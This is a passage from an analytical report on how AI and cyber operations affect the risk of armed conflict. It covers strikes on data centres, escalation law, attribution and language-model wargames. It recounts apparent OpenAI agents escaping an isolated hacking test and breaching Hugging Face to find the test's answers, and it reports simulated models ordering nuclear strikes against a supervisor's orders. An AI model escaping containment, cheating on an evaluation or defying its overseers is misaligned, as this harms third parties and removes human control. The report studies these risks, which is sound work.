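Amazon's sites in both Gulf countries were still offline in September, according to *The Gulf's AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (Hindustan Times, 2026). *Iran Drone Strikes on Amazon Data Centers Are Permanently Deleting Customer Data* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that some customers had lost data permanently. Iran's announcement in July that cruise missiles had destroyed Amazon's main Bahrain site has less support. *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (TechSpot, 2026) attributes the claim only to the Revolutionary Guard and state-linked media.

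Iran justified the March strikes on the data centres by saying they supported enemy military and intelligence work. No public evidence confirms that any armed force used these buildings. American rules normally require the Pentagon's cloud data to stay in the United States or on US bases. Some military use is still possible, because running AI software close to the fighting would reduce delays.

### When a civilian object becomes a lawful target

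Article 52(2) of Additional Protocol I sets two conditions for attacking an object. The object must make an effective contribution to military action by its nature, location, purpose or use. Destroying, capturing or neutralising it must also offer a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". Iran, Israel and the United States have not joined the protocol, but the same test binds them as customary law, according to Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*.

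Whether a port, airliner or data centre is a military objective usually depends on its present use or its "purpose", meaning its intended future use. A contract between the owner and an army isn't enough to make it one. An airliner in the Pentagon's emergency scheme remains a civilian object while it carries tourists, but it can become a target when it carries troops to a war. A data centre is a military objective if it runs targeting software for forces in the conflict, but not merely because someone once trained a military model there.

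An attacker must establish beforehand that an object is a lawful target and, on the prevailing view, must treat it as civilian in case of doubt. Iranian state television said that the Revolutionary Guard had attacked the data centres "to identify the role of these centres" in supporting the enemy. Just Security rejects this justification because an attacker can't bomb a building to find out whether it was a lawful target. The strikes were unlawful if the buildings had no military use and were not almost certain to be put to one.

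An attack on a lawful target must still be proportionate, but governments disagree about which damage counts. Suppose a data centre has 100 halls and an army uses one. The United States and Israel hold that the whole building is a military objective, so an attacker need not count the damage to the other 99 halls if it can't hit one hall without damaging the rest. The ICRC holds that the attacker must count that damage and must, where feasible, choose a narrower method, such as a cyber operation against the military servers. If the army keeps backups elsewhere, destroying the centre brings only a small military advantage, which justifies less civilian harm.

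Both sides agree that an attacker must count foreseeable deaths and injuries outside the building, for example if a hospital loses a critical service. Inconvenience doesn't count, and lawyers disagree about whether the loss of data or of a system's function does. In principle, the proportionality rule therefore gives considerable protection to patients who depend on a cloud service, but little to someone who can't reach a bank account for a week. An attacker may not know which services a data centre hosts.

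Defenders must also take feasible steps to keep civilians away from the effects of attacks. This could mean using separate military data centres, or at least not mixing military programs with hospital records. Separation costs money and may give an army less computing power, but it would also have made Iran's justification much harder to sustain.

### Is logistics AI harmless support?

There is a reasonable case for treating logistics AI as harmless. Like maintenance software, it doesn't choose targets, and it helps deliver food and medicine as well as shells. Ukraine's supply robots travel routes where drivers are often killed. Forecasting software also seems to have had only modest effects so far, improving accuracy by a few per cent, mostly in simulations.

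The opposite view starts from how long a force can keep fighting:

days of supply = stock / (daily use − daily deliveries)

An army with 30,000 shells that fires 1,000 a day and receives 600 can continue for 75 days. If better routing and forecasting raise deliveries by a third, to 800 a day, it can continue for twice as long, 150 days. If deliveries reach 1,000 a day, it can continue indefinitely. The army could instead use the extra shells to fire faster. In September, Reed described the aim as being able to "out-deliver the adversary" in ammunition, batteries and medical supplies.

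The second view is closer to the truth, although software can't make up for shells that haven't been produced. It helps most when supplies exist but are late or in the wrong place. Ukraine's supply robots, which are mostly under human control, already help brigades hold positions that lorries can't reach. The American forecasting tools have not yet had a comparable effect, and their makers have tested them mainly on peacetime demand.

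## Can a cyberattack lead to conventional war?

Iran used drones to attack Amazon's data centres, but attackers more often reach a data centre through its network. Governments have carried out hundreds of cyber operations against one another since 2000, and none is publicly known to have started a conventional war. Most of them took place in peacetime or in wars that had already begun, so they are weaker evidence of what a cyberattack would do in an acute crisis between armed rivals.

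A cyber operation uses computer code to enter, disrupt or damage someone else's systems. Espionage copies information and leaves the system working, whereas a cyberattack disrupts or destroys something. Both usually start with the same kind of break-in, so one can look like the other.

### Four routes to armed force

The most direct route from a cyberattack to conventional war is armed retaliation. If a cyberattack does serious damage, for example by making a chemical plant explode, the victim's government might work out who was responsible, decide that sanctions or a cyberattack of its own would be too weak, and send bombers.

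Espionage can lead to war by mistake. Suppose spies break into the network that runs a rival's air defences to learn how it works. The access that lets them copy files might also let them switch off the radars. If the rival discovers them during a crisis, it can't tell whether they intend to copy files or disable the radars, and it may attack while its radars still work.

A government may also strike first because it fears losing its weapons or communications. A credible report that the enemy could disable its missiles may be enough, even without evidence of an intrusion, if leaders conclude that they must fire the missiles soon or lose the use of them.

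Finally, an attack can affect civilian systems. Code written for a military network might spread to a hospital in a neighbouring country, or the attack might disrupt a provider that serves both. If patients die, a government that had no part in the conflict has to decide how to respond.

### When a cyber operation counts as an armed attack

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids the use of force between states, and Article 51 preserves a right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice held that only the gravest uses of force are armed attacks, as distinguished by their "scale and effects". The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), written by a group of international lawyers at the invitation of a NATO-accredited research centre, applies the same test to cyber operations. Under this test, an operation that kills people or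 destroys a significant amount of property is an armed attack, but espionage or a brief interruption of a non-essential service is not.

The Tallinn lawyers disagreed about whether a cyberattack that does great harm without physical damage, such as one that shuts down a major stock exchange, counts as an armed attack. France declared in 2019 that considerable economic damage could be enough. The United States has long held that any unlawful use of force can justify self-defence, so it does not recognise a gap between a use of force and an armed attack. Most of the Tallinn lawyers also considered intention irrelevant, so if a spy accidentally wrecks a country's power grid, that country may have suffered an armed attack.

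A state that has suffered an armed attack may respond with conventional weapons, even if the attack was a cyberattack, but only as far as necessary to stop the attack or prevent its continuation. A strike several months later looks more like punishment, which the UN Charter doesn't allow. Delays in attribution (establishing who carried out an attack and on whose orders) therefore weaken both the legal and political case for force.

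NATO announced in 2014 that a cyberattack could lead its members to invoke Article 5, the treaty clause under which an armed attack on one ally counts as an attack on all. The allies decide case by case and have not published a threshold, since that would show attackers how much damage they could safely do. In 2021 the allies added that "significant malicious cumulative cyber activities" might together amount to an armed attack. If Article 5 is invoked, each ally still chooses its own response. Albania, a NATO member, considered invoking it in 2022 after Iranian hackers disrupted government services, but broke off diplomatic relations with Iran instead.

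### Five test cases

| Case | Response to the cyber operation | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet, found in 2010 | Cyberattacks that US officials blamed on Iran | Substitution for force |
| NotPetya, 2017 | Sanctions and criminal charges | Action within an existing war, with spillover |
| US operation against Iran, June 2019 | No known armed response | Substitution for force |
| Hamas operation against Israel, May 2019 | Air strike on a building | Escalation to force, but within an existing conflict |
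| Viasat, February 2022 | Public blame and sanctions | Action within a war, with spillover |

Stuxnet was a computer worm that reached Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz and varied the speed of its centrifuges until some broke, while showing the operators normal readings. The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group, estimated that it may have destroyed about 1,000 of roughly 9,000 machines. Journalists traced it to the United States and Israel, neither of which has officially confirmed a role. The Tallinn lawyers agreed that Stuxnet was a use of force, and some thought it was an armed attack. Of the five operations, it was the most likely to have justified armed retaliation in peacetime, but Iran did not respond with force. According to the journalist David Sanger, American officials hoped the worm would help persuade Israel not to bomb Iran's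 nuclear sites, but Israel and the United States both bombed Natanz in June 2025.

NotPetya began as an attack on Ukraine, where Russia had been fighting since 2014. Russian military intelligence hid the code in an update to Ukrainian tax software, and it spread to the networks of multinational companies, including the Danish shipping line Maersk and the American drug maker Merck. The White House put the damage at about $10 billion. This is the clearest test of spillover because companies in NATO countries suffered heavy losses. Washington and London publicly blamed Russia almost eight months later, and no government responded with force. But nobody is known to have died as a direct result, so the case does not show how NATO would have reacted if the attack had killed many hospital patients.

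In June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone. President Trump approved air strikes and then called them off, saying that about 150 deaths would be out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. American leaders chose a cyber operation instead because it was unlikely to kill anyone, and US Cyber Command attacked Iranian computers. Unnamed officials told American newspapers that the targets included systems for controlling missile launches and a database that the Revolutionary Guard used to plan attacks on oil tankers. Iran said the operation had failed.

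The Israeli case comes closest to a cyberattack leading to war through retaliation. On 5 May 2019, the Israeli army announced that it had blocked a Hamas cyber operation and then bombed the building where the hackers worked. This was an armed response to hacking, but Hamas and other groups fired nearly 700 rockets at Israel in the same two days, and Israel was already bombing hundreds of other targets in Gaza. The hackers were probably one more target in a fight already under way.

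About an hour before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022, Russian hackers sent destructive commands to modems on a satellite network owned by the American company Viasat. Tens of thousands of modems stopped working across Europe. In Germany, the manufacturer Enercon lost remote contact with about 5,800 wind turbines, although they kept producing power. Moscow had already massed forces on the border and decided to invade, so the cyberattack supported the invasion but did not cause it.

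### The sceptics' evidence

Larger samples are consistent with these cases. *Cyber Strategy* (2018), by Brandon Valeriano, Benjamin Jensen and Ryan Maness, catalogues 192 cyber operations between rival states from 2000 to 2014 by purpose, severity and whether the target made a concession. Only around one in twenty produced a concession, and severe operations were rare. Valeriano and Jensen later extended the data through 2016, for a total of 272 operations. Roughly a third of these drew a cyber response within a year, usually of similar or lower severity.

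These numbers can't rule out a small risk. If none of 192 similar and independent operations caused a war, the chance per operation could still be as high as about 1.6% (roughly 3 / 192) at the usual 95% confidence level. The operations also weren't a random sample of what governments could do. States that fear retaliation choose targets and effects that are unlikely to provoke it, and that restraint may explain the record. The data therefore don't show that a state could safely black out a capital city.

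*Cyber Operations as Imperfect Tools of Escalation* (Erica Borghard and Shawn Lonergan, 2019) offers an explanation for this pattern. An air force can usually use the same type of missile against many different buildings, but a cyber operation needs a way into a particular system, which can take months to find and disappears if the owner installs an update. A government under attack may therefore have no suitable cyber response ready. Even if it does, the effect is uncertain, and the response would reveal a method the government might prefer to save. Bombs are available at once, but Borghard and Lonergan think leaders will seldom choose them because most cyberattacks do limited damage. The argument is theoretical, though Stuxnet and NotPetya fit it.

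Public attitudes may add to the restraint. In *Escalation Firebreaks in the Cyber, Conventional, and Nuclear Domains* (2019), Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider described attacks on the United States to American adults, varying the means of attack but not the consequences, and asked how the country should respond. Respondents were much less willing to retaliate with force after a cyberattack than after a conventional attack. Kreps and Schneider call this a firebreak, a gap that people hesitate to cross even when the damage alone would justify it.

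The firebreak may not hold when people die. Ryan Shandler and colleagues showed simulated television reports of attacks to 1,848 people in the United States, Britain and Israel, and found strong support for retaliation after lethal cyberattacks but not after non-lethal ones. The experiment concerned terrorism, and neither study tested the leaders who would have to order a response. Together, the studies still suggest that deaths would matter more than financial losses, which is consistent with the muted response to NotPetya.

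### Why a crisis may be different

The political scientists Jason Healey and Robert Jervis accept much of this evidence but dispute how far it extends. In *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (2020), they argue that cyber operations relieve pressure when relations are fairly calm, as in June 2019, but can add to it once both sides expect war. A large surprise attack on the enemy's networks then becomes more attractive, and each side knows that the other may be considering one.

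A simple calculation shows how much a crisis could raise the risk of armed retaliation. Suppose retaliation requires that the attack succeeds, that the victim identifies the attacker, that its leaders find the damage intolerable, and that they prefer force to their other options. If each step has a 30% chance, the chance of all four is less than 1% (0.3⁴). If a crisis raises each to 70%, the chance of all four is 24%. These percentages are invented, but the steps do tend to become more likely together, because frightened leaders are quicker to assign blame and to use force. We can't estimate the size of that increase using only data from calmer years.

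Ben Buchanan's *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (2016) explains why espionage is easy to misread. A government that wants the option of a cyberattack has to break in well beforehand, for the reasons Borghard and Lonergan give. A government that only wants warning of attacks also has reason to break into its rivals' networks, where it can see attacks being prepared. The victim finds the same intrusion in both cases, and if it responds by breaking into more of the other side's networks, both end up less secure.

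In February 1998, while the United States was preparing for possible air strikes on Iraq, someone broke into a series of American military networks. Some of the traffic had passed through the United Arab Emirates, and senior officials suspected Iraq. Within weeks, investigators traced the break-ins to two teenagers in California and a young Israeli who had coached them. In 2024, American agencies reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group known as Volt Typhoon had kept access to some US infrastructure networks for at least five years. The agencies concluded that the group was preparing for sabotage in a future conflict, because the targets had little value for ordinary espionage. China denied involvement. The United States publicised the intrusions and removed malware from routers, but did not use force.

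The most dangerous networks to enter are probably those that serve both nuclear and conventional forces. James Acton calls this overlap entanglement in *Escalation Through Entanglement* (2018). American early-warning satellites, for example, detect nuclear missile launches but also help intercept conventional missiles. An enemy in a conventional war might hack the satellites' ground stations only to get its conventional missiles past American defenses. The United States could mistake the loss of warning for the start of a nuclear attack, and the Pentagon's 2018 nuclear policy listed attacks on warning and command systems among those that might justify a nuclear response. Acton infers these possibilities from how the systems are built, and no war has tested them.

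Secrecy creates a further problem. In *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons*, the political scientist Jon Lindsay warns that hacking nuclear command systems risks confusion and "rational miscalculation" in a crisis. An attacker who has found a way to disable the enemy's missiles can't announce it, because the enemy would then repair the fault. Both sides then have a sensible reason to stand firm, since the attacker believes the missiles won't work and the enemy believes they will.

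The best experimental test of the fear of losing weapons partly contradicts the standard account. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) reports on a wargame in which 580 players, working in teams, acted as the leaders of a country in a crisis with a nuclear-armed rival. The game was designed to examine how cyber operations affect nuclear stability (Hoover Institution, *Wargaming and Crisis Simulation Initiative*). Its four versions varied whether a team had a cyber weapon against the rival's nuclear command system and whether its own system had a similar weakness.

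In a wargame run by Schneider and colleagues, the greater danger came from teams that had a cyber weapon, because they trusted it too much and planned more aggressive attacks on the rival's nuclear forces. This suggests that overconfidence might lead leaders to strike first. The study found little support for the idea that fear would do so, since teams that knew of a weakness in their own system did not rush to use nuclear weapons before they lost them. To a lesser extent, teams with a weakness tended to give lower commanders launch authority in advance or to experiment with automation, both of which raise the risk of an accidental launch.

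A wargame can't reproduce the fear of a real nuclear war. Players also decided in teams, so there were far fewer independent decisions than players. With five players to a team, 580 people would make 116 teams, or 29 for each version. That is enough to show a large difference between versions but not to detect a rare response. If one cabinet in a hundred would panic and launch, 29 teams would most likely include none.

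### What AI changes in speed and volume

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) announced on 24 November 2026 that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that many attackers use frameworks that security professionals developed for testing defences. These programs direct AI agents to search a network for weaknesses, try to exploit them and learn from each failure. They are dual-use in the broad sense, because companies can also use them to find their own weaknesses before attackers do. The most prominent, Artex, was reportedly used in a breach at the European Commission in October.

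The NCSC found no new kinds of weakness in these attacks, and for now the agents are easy to detect because they make so much noise on a network. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), part of its annual review, the NCSC considers AI unlikely to change attackers' basic goals and highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency. This is somewhat reassuring about deliberate war, because easier hacking doesn't by itself give a government a reason to start one. It is less reassuring about misread espionage and spillover, which can lead to war even if nobody wants one.

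More cyber operations mean a higher risk of war, even if each one is very unlikely to start it. Suppose one in 10,000 state operations leads to armed force. At 200 operations a year, the chance of at least one such outcome is about 2% a year, and at 2,000 it is about 18%. This assumes that the additional operations resemble the old ones. If most of them are thefts by criminals, which governments seldom mistake for military attacks, the risk rises much less. A large number of minor intrusions could also make NATO's phrase about cumulative activities matter in practice, which it hasn't so far, but only if the allies could show that one state was behind many of them.

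AI also undermines part of Borghard and Lonergan's argument, that a retaliating government has no cyber response ready because access takes months to find. In Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026), the head of the NCSC says AI can now discover long-tolerated weaknesses "at a scale that was once unimaginable". If finding access takes days, leaders can more often answer a cyberattack with another during the same crisis. That could keep them from using bombs, as in June 2019, or speed up an exchange that neither side controls. Their other point, that most cyberattacks do limited damage, still holds. Defenders can also use AI to find and repair more faults, and the Linux project alone patched over a thousand in a single month.

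Defenders are automating their responses to keep up with the speed of attacks. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), a public warning issued on 5 December, describes largely automated campaigns since at least October against infrastructure, government bodies and police forces around the world. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI.) The warning advises organisations to let software cancel stolen credentials and isolate infected machines immediately, and to have people review those actions afterwards.

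This is good advice for a company, whose worst outcome is usually a few hours offline. But on a military network, automatic isolation could cut off a radar station or a command post when commanders most need to hear from it. They would see a loss of communications, as they would expect at the start of an attack. Armed forces that automate containment should therefore ensure that commanders learn at once when their own software has cut a link. They should also keep automatic containment separate from any retaliation against the attacker's computers, which a person should approve only after considering who the attacker is.

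### An intrusion that nobody ordered

In July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, discovered an intrusion into its internal systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributes the whole intrusion to autonomous AI agents. The agents used a malicious dataset to run their code on one of the company's servers, then stole credentials and spread to several groups of servers over a weekend.

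The company used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, a task that would normally take days. It first tried leading commercial models, but their safety filters blocked requests containing the intruders' commands, so it switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own computers. By 16 July the company knew a great deal about what the intruders had done, but not who they were or which model they were running on. It reported the case to the police.

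Five days later, OpenAI announced that the agents were its own. They had escaped from an isolated test of their hacking skills and gone to Hugging Face as a likely source of the test's answers, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The two companies' first accounts of how the agents got in did not match. Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) summarises a later investigation by METR, an independent research institute, which found that about 700 agents had taken part over six days. Around 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board.

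The intrusion fell far short of an armed attack, since the agents copied data and damaged nothing important. It is relevant here because an investigator would ask about the motive and who gave the orders. People at OpenAI ordered a test, but nobody ordered the break-in. Under the usual rules, a state is responsible for a private company's conduct only if it instructed, directed or controlled that conduct, so the United States would not be responsible for these agents simply because OpenAI is American. But if the agents had looked for the test answers at a Chinese missile manufacturer during a crisis over Taiwan, Beijing would have found hundreds of coordinated intruders inside a military supplier, running on a leading American company's technology, and would have had little reason to believe that they were trying to cheat on a test.

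Hugging Face believed OpenAI, and its chief executive quickly said that there had been no malicious intent. Both are American companies in the same industry, and OpenAI came forward on its own. A company that feared lawsuits, or whose government told it to keep quiet, might take much longer to come forward.

### Attribution when many attackers use the same agents

Investigators usually identify hackers from a combination of clues: the tools they use, the servers they rent, their working hours, mistakes in their code and the targets they choose. AI agents weaken several of these. They work around the clock, and the code they write need not reflect one programmer's habits. The FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use Artex. If the two are equally likely to use it, finding Artex in a network leaves the odds of a state attack exactly where they were before:

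odds of a state attack after the clue = odds before × (how often states leave the clue / how often criminals leave it)

In its December warning, the FBI lists about a hundred internet addresses linked to recent attacks, but cautions that cloud providers reassign them, so one an attacker used in October may belong to an innocent customer by December. The FBI also gives signs of Artex, such as the tool's name in the labels a program sends to websites, but notes that attackers can alter or fake these labels. A state could easily pass as a criminal gang. A criminal could also leave traces that point to a state, which is more dangerous in a crisis. The FBI did not identify anyone responsible for the campaigns (Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*).

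AI has much less effect on the evidence that governments trust most. An informant, an intercepted order or access to the attacker's own network can still reveal who gave the instructions. AI agents may also leave longer records than people do, and defenders can use AI to analyse those records faster. The Hugging Face case suggests that AI will speed up reconstructing an attack far more than identifying the attacker. That gap could be dangerous, because leaders may know within hours how much damage an attack has done but wait weeks to learn who was responsible.

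### Suspicion without an attack

Faulty equipment and software were the main cause of a series of outages in November 2026 that many Americans suspected was a cyberattack. Over four working days, failures hit Microsoft's email services, air traffic, JPMorgan Chase, United Airlines, Apple and a classified network at the National Security Agency (NSA). *MAGA questions Trump administration after wave of tech outages* (Matthews, 2026) describes a nationwide halt to flights that lasted about four and a half hours, the longest since the attacks of 11 September 2001. Officials attributed the halt to a data overload involving a newly installed router.

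Laura Loomer, a prominent supporter of President Trump, called the tech outages "very clearly a coordinated cyber attack" but gave no evidence. Senator Josh Hawley said that if they were a coincidence, it was the greatest in history. Senator John Kennedy believed hackers had caused some of them but conceded he had no evidence of coordination. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, denied any coordinated or state-sponsored attack (Chiacu, Alper and Stone, 2026, *As criticism mounts, Trump administration says tech outages not coordinated*). The White House's *No Indication of a Cyberattack* (2026) repeated the denial, but the most vocal doubters were not satisfied.

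The suspicion was understandable because real attacks happened at the same time. Hackers had put malicious code into Optimizely software used on the websites of 178 organisations, apparently to steal card details and cryptocurrency. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, also mention a breach of an unclassified CIA system. No evidence connects either incident to the outages.

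AI contributed indirectly to the confusion. As it finds more software flaws, organisations rush to install more patches, and rushed patches sometimes break things. Clayton blamed the NSA's disruption on patches for a flaw that AI had found, but the agency attributed it to routine maintenance. If that pattern continues, failures that look like attacks will become more common at the same time as actual attacks do.

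In the remarks that Matthews quotes, nobody named a foreign government or called for retaliation, and the administration had several days to establish the causes. It would have less time if flights stopped and a classified network failed while American and Chinese warships faced each other near Taiwan. Governments can ask each other directly about an incident. In 2013 the United States and Russia agreed to use the communications link between their nuclear risk centres for serious cyber incidents, and Washington used it in 2016 to warn Moscow about interference in the presidential election. Such a link helps most when the other side can quickly find out whether its own people, companies or software were involved, because a denial made before checking is weak evidence.

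## Escalation when AI advises leaders or controls forces

AI could make a crisis harder to control in three ways. Opposing automated systems may react to each other before people can step in. Leaders may have less time to decide because events move faster, and a communications link between rival governments helps only if leaders have time to use it. Governments may also take risks with machines that they would not take with crews.

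### When automated forces answer each other

Suppose two navies each have a system that responds to the other's last act with 1.2 times the force. If the first act has a force of 1, the first reply has a force of 1.2 and the second 1.44. If each reply takes 30 seconds, the tenth comes five minutes after the first act, with a force of 1.2¹⁰, or about 6.2.

Two navies can escalate this way without either wanting to. A system designed to reply in kind will use 20 percent too much force if it overestimates the damage it has suffered by 20 percent. People make similar mistakes. In 2003 the neuroscientist Sukhwinder Shergill and colleagues had pairs of volunteers take turns pressing on each other's fingers, and told each to match the last push. The force rose by more than a third with every turn.

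In general, if one side multiplies the force by a and the other by b, then

level after n replies from each side = first level × (ab)ⁿ

The exchange grows if ab is greater than 1 and dies down if it is less, so restraint on one side can be enough.

| Rule | Level after ten replies |
|---|---|
| Both systems reply with 1.2 times the force | 6.2 |
| The same, but neither may exceed a level of 2 | 2 |
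| The same, but only one system has that cap | At most 2.4 |
| The same, with a pause after every third reply that nobody uses | 6.2, but later |
| The same, with commanders halving the level at each pause | 0.8 |
| One system replies with 1.2 times the force, the other with 0.8 | 0.8 |

A pause changes the result only if someone uses it to change the orders. A cap on the level of fire works without human intervention, but the two systems keep exchanging fire at that level until someone stops them.

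Escalation involving military AI is usually compared with automated trading. On 6 May 2010 American share prices fell by about 9% and recovered most of the loss within about half an hour. In one 14-second stretch, high-speed trading programs traded more than 27,000 futures contracts, mostly back and forth with one another. Futures stopped falling after the exchange's safeguards paused trading for five seconds.

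The comparison holds in that programs following sensible rules produced a result nobody intended, and a very short pause was enough to break the cycle. But an exchange can halt all its traders at once, while no one has that power over two navies, and each would have to trust the other to pause. Exchanges also cancelled many of the day's most absurd trades afterwards, but the sinking of a ship can't be undone. War does have physical limits that markets lack, because ships take hours to arrive and launchers run out of missiles. Runaway escalation is therefore most plausible between forces already within range of each other, and there is no well-documented case of it.

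### Less time to decide

On 26 September 1983 the Soviet early-warning system showed five American missiles in flight. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, had only minutes to assess the warning. He reported a false alarm, partly because he thought a real first strike would involve far more missiles. The satellites had registered sunlight on clouds as missile launches.

James Johnson argues in *Artificial Intelligence* (2020) that AI will mostly reinforce the effects of other advanced weapons, speeding up war and leaving leaders less time for judgement. Beliefs about a rival's AI may matter as much as its real abilities, since a government that expects a very fast attack will prepare to respond quickly.

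Faster analysis can also give leaders more time to think. If software cuts the time needed to check a warning from ten minutes to two, they gain eight minutes, unless the armed forces use that time to respond sooner. The American think tank RAND (2018) pointed out that AI could influence decisions about escalation by giving advice, even if it had no connection to a launcher.

### RAND's wargame with thinking machines

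RAND's 2020 report *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* describes a wargame in which China, the United States and American allies had large numbers of autonomous systems. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese think tank, has published a move-by-move account of the game.

On its AI's advice, China sent a single destroyer to blockade a single Japanese port. The Americans could not see the point of the move, and the blockade failed. China then began unrestricted submarine operations and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship. When Japan and the United States sent aircraft to hunt the submarines, China shot down uncrewed ones. The allies responded by sinking a crewed Chinese submarine, which caused the first deaths. China launched a full-scale missile attack on the allied fleets, which withdrew with damage and casualties. The American players said they would next have considered attacking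 China's aircraft carriers.

RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems had led to inadvertent escalation, but the published sequence of moves shows two other problems more clearly. The AI recommended a move that the other side could not interpret, and the uncrewed ships and aircraft gave China targets it could attack without killing anyone. The allies tolerated some of those losses, then sank a crewed submarine.

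RAND considers escalation less likely when people make the decisions and machines do most of the fighting, and more likely when machines make the decisions and people do most of the fighting. The allies in the game were closer to the first arrangement, but this left the initiative to China. Because this was a single game about forces that neither side yet had, it is better evidence of how a crisis could go wrong than of how often crises would go wrong.

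### Language models in the role of leaders

More recent experiments let language models make the decisions. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had copies of one model govern eight fictional countries. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) gave models and national-security experts the same simulated crisis near Taiwan. Kenneth Payne of King's College London had models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers (Payne, 2026, *AI Arms and Influence*). In the newest large test, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked models to recommend an action in 151 scenarios, half of them about escalation.

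| Study | Models | Rules | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivera and colleagues | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 2, Llama 2, and GPT-4 without safety training | 14 turns, 27 possible actions from talks to nuclear attack | 10 runs for each model in each of three scenarios |
| Lamparth and colleagues | GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, compared with 214 experts in 48 teams | Two moves, 21 possible actions | 80 simulated games per set-up |
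| Payne | GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 3 Flash | Up to 40 turns; both sides announce an intention, then act at the same time | 21 games, 329 turns |
| Jensen and colleagues | Eight, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 | One multiple-choice question at a time, asked five times | About 380,000 answers |

The 2024 results describe models that developers have long since replaced. In Rivera and colleagues' game, all five models escalated at first, even when no country had attacked another beforehand. GPT-4 and Claude 2 never used nuclear weapons. Nuclear attacks made up 0.1–0.2% of the actions of GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, and about 7% of the actions of the version of GPT-4 without safety training. That version once justified an attack with the words "We have it! Let's use it."

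Lamparth and colleagues found considerable overall agreement between models and experts, but also important differences. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 actions about as often as the experts did, but the more capable GPT-4o matched them on only nine. Describing all the simulated team members as "strict pacifists" or as "aggressive sociopaths" made no significant difference to what the models chose. The simulated advisers also rarely disagreed with one another, so a commander would have missed objections that a real staff might raise.

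Payne's results from 2026 look much more alarming. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. No player chose any of the eight available concessions, which ranged from a minimal one to surrender. Models reached all-out nuclear war three times, twice because a rule simulating accidents had made GPT-5.2's move more violent than the one it chose. When one side made a nuclear threat or attack, the other de-escalated only 25% of the time.

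Jensen and colleagues found far less nuclear use. In the escalation scenarios, every model chose it in under 2% of answers, and Claude never did. Models chose nuclear threats in 8% to 22% of answers.

GPT-5.2 took part in both tests, so differences between the models alone can't explain the gap. It used nuclear weapons in 64% of its games but in under 2% of its separate answers. Part of the difference arises because each game gave it many chances to use them. Games lasted about 16 turns on average, and a 2% chance per turn would produce at least one nuclear attack in about 28% of games (1 − 0.98¹⁶). The rest probably comes from the rules and from the pressure that earlier moves build up in a long game.

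A 2025 study by Xu and colleagues, which Fujimoto and Benz summarise, is a closer follow-up to the 2024 game. It tested 12 newer models and also found catastrophic choices, including nuclear strikes in defiance of a supervisor's orders. Better reasoning did not eliminate these choices.

### What the simulations can and cannot show

A simulated leader loses nothing when a city is destroyed. Payne's rules make this worse by giving territory to whichever side takes the more escalatory action, in proportion to the gap between the two sides' actions. Combat wears down both sides' forces, but civilian deaths don't affect who wins. Escalating therefore helps a model win, so the 95% figure partly reflects the rules. Lamparth and colleagues' comparison is fairer on this point because the human experts weren't risking anything either.

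The wording of the task also strongly affects the results. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, a 2026 study of nine models, changed only the language of a simple conflict game, and some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often in Japanese than in English. Several models refused to answer a direct question about nuclear use but played when the same choice appeared as a move in an academic game. In Payne's games, GPT-5.2 rarely used nuclear weapons when there was no deadline but used them in every game with a deadline. The deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may have contributed. Jensen and colleagues found that models chose a nuclear threat or attack in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Some of that difference may reflect the countries' real doctrines.

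Instructions intended to restrain a model can also backfire. Lamparth and colleagues told the models that the president's priorities were, in order, to protect American lives, limit damage to the fleet and avoid escalating the crisis. GPT-3.5 fired on Chinese vessels more often when the briefing included those priorities.

A language model could influence a nuclear decision simply by summarising the situation, especially if automation bias keeps tired officers from questioning it. This weakens the most important objection, which is that a general can ignore a reckless suggestion and nobody in these studies proposes letting a language model launch missiles. Military staffs already use models similar to those studied, as the United States did with Claude in the Iran war. The Pentagon's plan for connecting its forces, JADC2, relies on AI to organise and analyse incoming information, and Fujimoto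 and Benz point out that the plan also includes linking in nuclear command and communications.

Inconsistency may be a more practical problem than aggression in AI advisers. In Jensen and colleagues' test, all five answers to the same escalation question agreed only 43% of the time. For 24% of the questions, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer who asks once sees a confident recommendation and can't tell whether another run would contradict it. Staffs that use these models should at least repeat the question, vary its wording and show commanders the disagreements. They also need to test the exact system they use, because its documents and instructions may change the answers.

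### When the losses are machines

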